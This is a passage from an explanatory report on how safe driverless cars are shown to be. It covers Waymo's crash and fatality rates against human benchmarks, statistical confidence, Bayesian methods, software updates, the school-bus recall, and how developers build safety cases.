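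When Waymo compares itself with human drivers, it counts only some of the crashes in the federal reports. It includes any crash in which something touched a Waymo vehicle in traffic, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which the Waymo was properly parked or nothing touched it, because police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too.

At least two deaths before July 2026 appear to meet this definition:

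- In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing car hit him and drove off. The federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, confirms that the automated system was driving and that the Waymo had no passengers.

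The second was the only Waymo fatality in NHTSA's data from June 2025 to May 2026, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* on tucson.com. Waymo doesn't publish a total for fatal crashes, so two is a minimum. Another man died in Dallas in August 2026 when a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as the headline of CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes. That death came after the June cut-off, and Waymo's mileage table doesn't include Dallas, so counting it would mean adding the matching miles too.

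Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, about a third below the human benchmark of 1.09. But the upper confidence limit is 2.32, so the record is compatible with a rate twice that of human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

The 1.09 figure is also only a rough comparison, because it counts deaths while the Waymo figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles. The matching human rate is therefore probably higher than 1.09, which would make Waymo's rate compare more favorably. The national figure also covers rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparisons cover only surface streets in a few cities.

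Other road users seem to have caused both deaths. Leaving those deaths out, as in the top row of the table, would mean leaving blameless human drivers out of the benchmark too, which would lower it. Leaving out crashes without contact can also hide mistakes. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge, and an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that two people in the truck complained of back pain. Even if they had died, Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not have included the crash, because nothing hit the Waymo.

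Waymo has two fatal crashes on record. To bring the upper limit on its fatal crash rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles, it needs to drive about 306 million more miles without another. That would take about 18 months at its pace in the first half of 2026, when it drove roughly 100 million miles. If its true rate is 0.74, it has only about a 10% chance of driving those miles without a fatal crash.

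A much safer fleet would be more likely to pass the test. If its true rate were 80% below the benchmark, it would have about an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with two or fewer fatal crashes. Large improvements in car safety can therefore be shown statistically, but only after the cars are in service.

### One failure in a billion hours

For aviation's strictest target, 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, the same formula gives

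3.00 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours without a failure

which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Ten thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would still need a century. By comparison, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 30 miles an hour is about 330 deaths per billion hours.

Two papers from 1993 explain why software engineers can't avoid this much testing by using cleverer methods. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the usual shortcuts, including redundancy, which relies on separate programs failing independently. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails in one hour out of a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three programs fail together in one hour out of a billion, and a few thousand hours of testing per program would seem to be enough.

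But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, so their programs can fail on the same inputs. If one failure in a thousand is common to all three programs, they fail together once in a million hours, a thousand times too often. To rule that out, the engineers would have to show that shared failures happen less than once in a billion hours, which brings back the original testing problem.

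Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, at City University in London, considered an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for some time without failing. That assessor should give it only about an even chance of running as long again without a failure. A thousand hours without failure would justify about even odds for the next thousand, but would be very weak evidence about the next billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that claims of such extreme reliability have to rest mostly on evidence other than testing, and that nobody knew how to turn that evidence into a number.

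Aircraft with flight-control software have built up long service records since certification, and defenders of aviation's methods can reasonably cite them. The regulators who approved the first such aircraft didn't have these records, so they had to rely on how engineers designed and checked the software. A regulator deciding on the first airliner without a pilot would be in the same position.

### What prior evidence can add

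Before a vehicle carries anyone, engineers have tested its brakes, reviewed its code and watched it on a closed track. Bayesian inference combines what they learned with the driving record. An assessor uses the earlier evidence to give each possible failure rate a probability, called a prior, and then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the rate predicts the driving record.

A Bayesian answer depends on the prior, and few people can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to address this problem. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can support, and the method assumes the worst case for everything else. Zhao and colleagues later applied it to the RAND question about road testing.

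A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate R, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles. The least favourable assumption that fits this belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of R and a 10% chance that it is just above R. The safer car is more likely to produce a clean record, so each mile without a death shifts the odds in its favour:

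odds after n miles = odds before × e^(0.9Rn)

The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means 19 to 1. That takes about 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in the standard calculation. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 300 million miles, and one who starts 10% sure needs 524 million. Good prior evidence can save most of the driving, while weak prior evidence saves none. (The last two figures exceed 275 million because they are for a stronger claim, a 95% probability that the car itself is safer than R.)

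One death can undo much of the benefit. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the fleet's death rate is between 1% and 10% of the human death rate, and the fleet drives 271 million miles. With no deaths, the assessor can be at least 99% confident that the fleet is safer than human drivers. With one death, that minimum falls to about 63%. The least favourable assumption is now that all of the assessor's 90% confidence sits at the 1% end, because a car that safe would almost never have killed anyone in that distance, so the death counts against the belief. A critic could fairly call this too pessimistic, since few assessors would put all their confidence there. But it shows how much the result can depend on how the prior spreads confidence between 1% and 10%, which nobody measured.

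The method helps little with aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If an assessor is already 90% sure that a system's failure rate is at most a tenth of that, a million flight hours without a failure raise those odds by less than 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly all the confidence has to come from the engineering evidence.

### New software and new cities

These calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same for every mile. But companies regularly change the software, and an update can remove one fault and introduce another. Miles driven before an update are therefore evidence about slightly different software.

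The strictest response is to restart the mileage count with each release. A company with Waymo's 2026 mileage that released new software every month would never have more than about 17 million miles on one version. Even without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. At that mileage, no company could prove that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

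Waymo instead pools nearly all its rider-only miles. It argues that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that vehicle-safety researchers commonly group several versions of a technology. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has done so far. Waymo uses a separate internal process to decide whether a new release is safe, because pooled miles can't establish that.

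After an update, an assessor can carry over some of their confidence in the old version. If they are 99% confident in the old version and 90% confident that the update made nothing worse, they can be at least 89% confident in the new one. After another update like that, the minimum falls to 79%, and after ten it is zero unless new miles have raised it. Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and Kizito Salako found in 2020 that even when a replacement is certain to be better, simply using the old system's results as the prior can make the replacement look more reliable than the evidence supports.

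Software updates don't always work as intended. Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and the company said it had fully deployed a software fix by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The growing fleet could account for some of the later incidents, so the rate per mile may have fallen, but a successful fix should have left very few incidents.

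Shared software also weakens the assumption that crashes are independent, because one fault can affect a whole fleet at once. A fleet can have a clean record until such a fault is triggered. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seemed to result.

Moving to a new city raises a similar problem because the software is the same but the roads are different. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but 4% above it in Austin, though it cautioned that the Austin sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's listed cities also get little snow, so 271 million miles there could not reveal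 a fault that appears only in snow. Evidence from old cities is still useful for skills that carry over, such as stopping at red lights, but is weakest on how the software will handle conditions specific to the new city.

### Using injuries and near misses to predict deaths

It takes much less driving to prove a low injury rate than a low death rate, because US roads have about 70 reported injuries for each death. Kalra and Paddock estimated that only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be needed to show that automated cars match the human rate. Showing an injury rate 20% lower than the human rate would take 161 million miles, and Waymo has already driven more than that.

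To estimate deaths from injuries, a researcher has to assume that the ratio between them is about the same for the machine as for people. If an automated car had half as many injuries as human drivers and its crashes were no more severe, it should also have about half as many deaths. But the machine has a different mix of crashes. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

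In its most severe published category, crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymo reports 95% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. The two deaths described above fit Waymo's definition, so they probably account for two of the three crashes. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, compared with Waymo's two. These numbers are far too small to show that Waymo's cars are worse at preventing deaths than injuries, particularly when other people seem to have caused both deaths. But they are a reason not to assume that 95% fewer serious crashes means 95% fewer deaths.

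There is a reasonable case that deaths will also fall a long way. Speeding, drunk driving and distraction are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo designs its cars to avoid them. In a Waymo study that simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulations are accurate, this is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that already happen, but not about new kinds that only an automated car would cause.

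Near misses can reveal some of those. In March 2026 a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its service area and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp, where it stayed for 45 minutes while other cars swerved round it. Nobody crashed, but the car made much the same mistake as the one near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo's recall filing on the school buses also reported no collisions, so counting crashes would not have revealed that fault. Engineers can see that either fault could kill someone and needs fixing without knowing the death rate.

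Estimating deaths from near misses is much harder, because it requires knowing how many near misses occur for each fatal crash. That number could be a thousand or a million, and there is no historical record of it for failures that human drivers never had.

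## What the crash records of driverless cars show

To find out whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, researchers compare the crashes per mile of each group. The difficulty is making sure that both rates count the same kinds of crashes and miles, and researchers' choices about what to count can change the result a lot.

### From crash reports to crash rates

Until 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact between an automated car and something else. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Human drivers often don't report much worse crashes. NHTSA estimates that police receive no report of 60% of the crashes that only damage property and 32%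 of those that injure someone. Comparing all reported robotaxi crashes with all reported human crashes would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

Waymo compares only crashes that set off an airbag, injured someone, or caused a serious injury or death. For the injury category, it also adds an estimate of the human drivers' crashes that are missing from police records. A national estimate is that 32% are missing, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. This raises the human benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 82% below the corrected benchmark and 74% below the uncorrected one. The national estimate may not fit every city, but most of the difference would remain without the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

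Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers also need to use the same unit. Waymo's rates are based on the number of vehicles in crashes. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's rates with the first figure would overstate the danger of its robotaxis relative to human drivers by about 70%.

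In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have about 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both cities. To calculate these benchmarks, Waymo uses police and mileage records from the counties where it operates, includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

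A fair comparison of crash rates has to account for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles in the centre. Their average is three crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers on every street, but drives three-quarters of its miles in the centre, would average five. Without weighting for location, the fleet would look 67% more dangerous than human drivers.

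### Waymo's own results

Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied this method to the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. They sorted the crashes into 11 types, which can show whether the cars do badly on one type despite a good average.

Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. It had 96% fewer of these with injuries than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). It also had statistically significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types, but some types are so rare that a moderate increase could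 have gone undetected.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had nearly five times as many miles. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, and the 3 serious crashes against 58 expected follow from those. The reduction is 94.8% before rounding, or 55 fewer crashes:

55 ÷ 0.948 ≈ 58 crashes expected from human drivers

58 − 55 = 3 crashes that Waymo actually had

The same arithmetic gives the other totals.

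| Outcome, over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Luck could easily have made the count of serious crashes one or six instead of three. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 85% and 99%. That is enough to conclude that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, but not that they have improved since January 2025, when the reduction was 85%.

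Results for single cities are even weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

The count of three also depends on police reports, which Waymo uses to decide whether an injury was serious. When it can't obtain the report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown". If three unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the total would double to six and the reduction would fall to 90%.

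The injury crashes are numerous enough to divide by type:

| Injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
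| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These figures show that pedestrians have benefited about as much as anyone, which is reassuring for those who worry, as Koopman does, that automation might protect passengers at pedestrians' expense. Rear-end crashes have fallen least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### A check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, addressed the reporting problem by removing robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than adding human crashes that police had missed. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint published in July, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies had filed from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about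 it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

The researchers removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 reports to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, occurred with the automation switched off, or involved no real crash, along with two that had no usable description. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be definitely or possibly reportable. Waymo accounted for 89 of those, including 64 in which its car had no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

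The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people normally report. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes in the sample, and counting all of them would put its rate 83% above the human rate. The researchers set aside 308 of them. The two rates would be equal if about 139 of those 308 (45%) were crashes that people normally report. Across all companies, federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers set aside. If that share applied to Waymo and those crashes were added back, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

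The results varied a lot between cities. The last column, worked out from the paper's own counts, covers only crashes with injuries.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 82% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
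| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | Waymo had none |

The Austin result is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. With one crash instead of two, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the area and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

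Teoh and colleagues give no single explanation for the rest of the spread, but they mention two differences in the data. Arizona's threshold for a police-reported crash was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the Phoenix benchmark includes more minor human crashes, which makes Waymo look better there. In the Bay Area, the human figures cover Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco.

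The damage threshold can't explain why San Francisco differs from Los Angeles, since both are in California. Missing reports of minor crashes may be part of the reason. In the Bay Area, 53% of the human crashes in police records involved an injury, compared with 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. If Bay Area police record fewer minor crashes, the human crash rate will look too low. When only injury crashes are counted, the three cities are within six percentage points of each other, although Waymo had just 14 such crashes. Streetsblog USA also suspected that inconsistent reporting explained the San Francisco figure.

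The choice of benchmark matters even for injuries. IIHS puts the human rate for the San Francisco area at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo puts it at 6.7, or about 4.6 before adding unreported crashes. Part of the difference must come from Waymo's heavier weighting of busy streets, and the two benchmarks also cover different years and areas. Waymo's benchmark probably better represents the streets its cars use, but it depends on a more complicated model. Even against IIHS's lower benchmark, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes.

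IIHS's study also found that, in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and others ran into them 40% less often. The second figure is uncertain, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. The sudden braking that Koopman and Widen worry about could still cause some of these crashes, although the figures don't suggest that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often than human drivers overall.

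### Newer cars and insurance claims

Waymo's cars are newer than the average human driver's, so their safety features could account for some of the difference, as Koopman and Widen warn. The best evidence on this comes from insurance claims. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, led two studies of the claims that other people made against Waymo for damage or injury. These claims don't depend on a police officer filing a report or on a researcher judging how bad a crash was. In the first study, covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims at all. The second covered 25.3 million miles and added a benchmark of cars from model years 2018 to 2021:

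| Waymo compared with | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Waymo had 12% as many property damage claims as the average car and 14% as many as a newer car. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims than average. The same calculation for injury claims gives a reduction of about 20%. These differences are far too small to account for Waymo's record.

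Swiss Re's work was not independent of Waymo. Waymo describes the comparison with newer cars as a collaboration, and IIHS's references list Waymo as the publisher of the second study. Three of that study's six authors, Gode, Scanlon and Victor, also co-wrote the crash study with Kusano.

### Other explanations for the gap

Company involvement is a fair reason to look harder at all these figures, because Waymo's staff have an interest in the result and peer reviewers can't check whether the company supplied the right data. The crash reports are public, and NHTSA can penalise a company that leaves something out, as it did after Cruise failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. There is no comparable check on mileage, and even IIHS had to rely on Waymo's figures. But to cancel out an 82% reduction, Waymo would have to be claiming more than five times its true mileage,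 and that would be hard to hide with such a visible fleet.

Companies also write the crash descriptions, and their wording may influence whoever reads them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used an AI language model to classify the descriptions and checked its answers against other fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the damaged areas showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. In a similar check, about 7% of the injury crashes had descriptions that didn't mention the injury. IIHS's researchers read many of the same descriptions, so some of their judgements may be too favourable to the companies, although they had the injury and airbag fields as well.

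A second possibility is that Waymo drives on easier roads. Both studies exclude freeways for Waymo and human drivers alike, and neither group drove much in snow. Speed is a bigger problem for IIHS's comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, against 8% of the human crashes. About 6% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 45 or above, against 37% of the human crashes. Police records gave no speed limit for about a quarter of the human crashes, too few to explain the difference. Waymo's cars were probably driving on slower streets, where crashes tend to be milder.

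Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood partly corrects for this, because the human drivers in its benchmark use the same areas. It does not adjust for the time of day, which could make Waymo look worse than it should. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This may be because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, but nobody has published the mileage by hour needed to check.

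Critics also point out that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Alcohol or drugs are involved in 28% of road deaths. As a rough estimate, if the benchmark lost that share of its serious crashes but hardly any of its miles, the expected number of serious crashes would fall from 58 to about 42, and Waymo's three would still be 93% fewer. The same adjustment would lower the injury reduction from 82% to about 75%.

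The objection that driverless cars are often empty does explain a substantial part of the difference in how often crashes injure someone. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt, but the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted. Jang measured the effect across several companies' driverless cars. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of those with driverless cars and 44% of those with driverless cars that had people inside. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, although trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed.

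Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag deployments in its own cars were 95% below the benchmark, and deployments in any vehicle involved were 82% below. Having fewer people on board prevents injuries without showing that the cars drive better. But empty seats can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, so most of the reduction in serious crashes must have another cause.

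Empty cars also add traffic. Streetsblog USA cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft vehicles do. A crash rate per mile doesn't count the harm from extra miles. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before it caused a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose.

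Together, these objections justify lowering the headline figures somewhat, and some of them overlap. None comes close to explaining why crashes with injuries or airbag deployments are so much rarer. Even 271 million miles, however, is too short a record to show a reduction in deaths.

### Other companies' cars

All the rates so far are for Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Of the crashes that IIHS judged reportable, 50 involved Cruise, 10 involved Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, and 10 involved the remaining companies combined. Zoox's record can't be judged without its mileage, because ten crashes would be very bad over 1 million miles but excellent over 100 million.

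The same study has no separate figures for Tesla. The cars Tesla sells to the public need a supervising driver, so they aren't comparable to driverless cars. The US reporting order doesn't cover Chinese fleets such as Apollo Go, and none of these studies gives a crash rate for them.

Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Across all the US companies' driverless cars, the share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was roughly a fifth to a half of the share among human drivers. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path were similarly under-represented. In more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck the other vehicle only about one time in nine. Leaving out Waymo gave almost the same estimate, but from so few crashes that the confidence interval is very wide. The other companies' cars may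 therefore share some of Waymo's strengths. However, a fleet could have this mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

Evidence from outside the taxi business shows how much automated driving systems can differ in safety. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed for SAE Level 4, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, which the paper estimates is roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the system wasn't tested on city streets. But Autoware and Waymo's software are both Level 4 systems, and approving one because of the other's record would be a serious mistake for a regulator.

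IIHS also warns that its own result may not apply to other companies, or even to the places where Waymo expands next.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop arm and flashes its red lights, because children may be about to cross the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car failed to stop properly for a school bus in Georgia. Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past it, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

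The problem was worst in Austin, Texas. On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the school district there that it had updated the software. The district replied that its buses had recorded five more violations since that letter, School Bus Fleet reports. After the 17 November update, Waymo said its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. It refused the district's request to suspend service while children were getting on and off buses.

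The violations continued into January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't issue penalties, lists incidents on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. The district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not completely fixed the problem.

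In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer says in the company's defence that none of the incidents involved a collision and that its cars are still safer around school buses than people are. One incident that Land Line describes gives the claim some support. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

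Testing Waymo's claim would require counting how often its cars and human drivers meet a stopped school bus, and how often each drives past. Crash statistics can't test this, because Waymo could have had the same 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries whether or not its cars drove past stopped buses, as long as no child stepped out from in front of a bus as one passed.

The evidence came instead from video cameras on the buses, which the school district used to report the violations to the police. In a district without those cameras, the same fault could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

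## The safety case a developer must make

A company launching its first driverless car has no record of driverless miles, and miles with a supervising driver are no substitute. It must therefore justify the launch with analysis, tests and simulation, and explain why these are enough. Engineers call this justification a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

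Safety cases are older than automated cars. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for every platform, because a company that only follows detailed rules can miss a hazard specific to its own equipment.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A developer starts with a broad claim, such as that its car can carry passengers around central Phoenix without a driver and without unreasonable risk. Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the developer divides it into narrower ones until a test, a calculation or an inspection can support each one. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the narrow claims, and those claims to the broad one. The developer must also state its assumptions, for example that technicians clean the sensors every night.

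Without the argument, a safety case would be only a collection of test results. A company might have 10,000 good test reports, none of which involves a child on a scooter. If it has to explain in writing why those tests cover the people its cars will meet, a reader might notice that such children are missing.

### Pedestrians at night

Suppose one of the narrower claims is that the car does not hit pedestrians at night. No developer could support that literally, because a person can step out too close for any brakes to stop the car in time. The developer can instead list the ways the car might hit someone, reduce each risk and estimate what remains. For example, the sensors may miss a person in dark clothes, or a parked van may hide someone until the last moment. The figures below are invented, and a real case would have far more branches.

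At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 44 feet per second. If it takes half a second to react, and a wet road lets it lose 13 feet per second of speed every second, its stopping distance is

44 × 0.5 + 44² ÷ (2 × 13) ≈ 96 feet

The car therefore needs to recognise a pedestrian in plain view from about 100 feet. The developer stages 3,000 encounters on a dark track, varying the people, clothes and weather, and the car recognises the pedestrian in time in every one. By the formula for a clean record, the chance of a miss is then no more than 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If people walk into the car's path, with enough room for it to stop, once every 100,000 miles at night, the remaining risk is at most

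1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 collision per 100 million miles

Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have about 34 pedestrian injury crashes per 100 million miles, day and night together, so this looks excellent.

But it assumes that the people in the track tests are representative of the people the car will encounter on the street. Suppose wheelchair users make up 2% of real encounters, none took part in the tests, and the car fails to detect half of them. Those failures alone would make the car miss 1 in 100 people and raise its collision rate to ten times the supposed maximum, even though all 3,000 tests were sound.

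The developer needs a different solution for the parked van. If someone steps out from behind it 50 feet ahead, a car doing 30 miles an hour on a wet road will still reach them at about 24. From 20 miles an hour, the same car stops in 48 feet. The developer can therefore make the car slow to 20 beside parked vehicles, which adds another claim to test. The car will still hit some people who step out 30 feet away, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

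| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a pedestrian in plain view from 100 feet | 3,000 staged encounters at night | The people in the tests resemble those on the street |
| It stops from 30 miles an hour within 96 feet in the wet | Brake tests on a wet track | Mechanics keep the tyres and brakes in good condition |
| It slows to 20 miles an hour beside parked vehicles | Simulated drives along thousands of streets | The simulator places vans and people realistically |
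| If it hits someone, it stops and stays where it is | Staged collisions with dummies | The car can tell that it has hit a person |

A developer could easily forget the last row, because the original claim was about not hitting anyone in the first place.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

Developers rely heavily on simulation because they can't safely repeat dangerous situations, such as a child running into the road, thousands of times with real cars. But if a simulator gives wet roads too much grip or makes pedestrians too predictable, even a billion simulated miles won't correct the error.

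The basic check is to run the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept, and should hold back some track results from tuning. If engineers have adjusted the simulator until it matches 50 track tests, its agreement with those 50 proves little, but agreement with another 20 that were held back is much better evidence.

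Engineers also vary the inputs to see which ones matter. If 5% less grip turns a near miss into a collision, the developer needs either a better measurement of grip or a larger safety margin. A simulator that engineers have checked only in dry weather can't support a claim about rain.

Braking is fairly easy to simulate because the physics is well understood. Headlight glare on a wet road is harder to reproduce, and people are harder still. Even a very accurate simulator can test only the situations that its designers or their data supply.

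Under the UN's new rules for automated driving, authorities judge whether a manufacturer's simulator is suitable and can ask for demonstrations or more tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and automated-driving companies in the United States, complained that the draft was too prescriptive on simulators, even covering the qualifications of individual staff. Checking results would be more useful than checking qualifications, but an authority that can't rerun the simulations has to rely partly on the competence of the people who ran them. The methods are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants at a UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle rules left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved.

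### UL 4600 and Waymo's method

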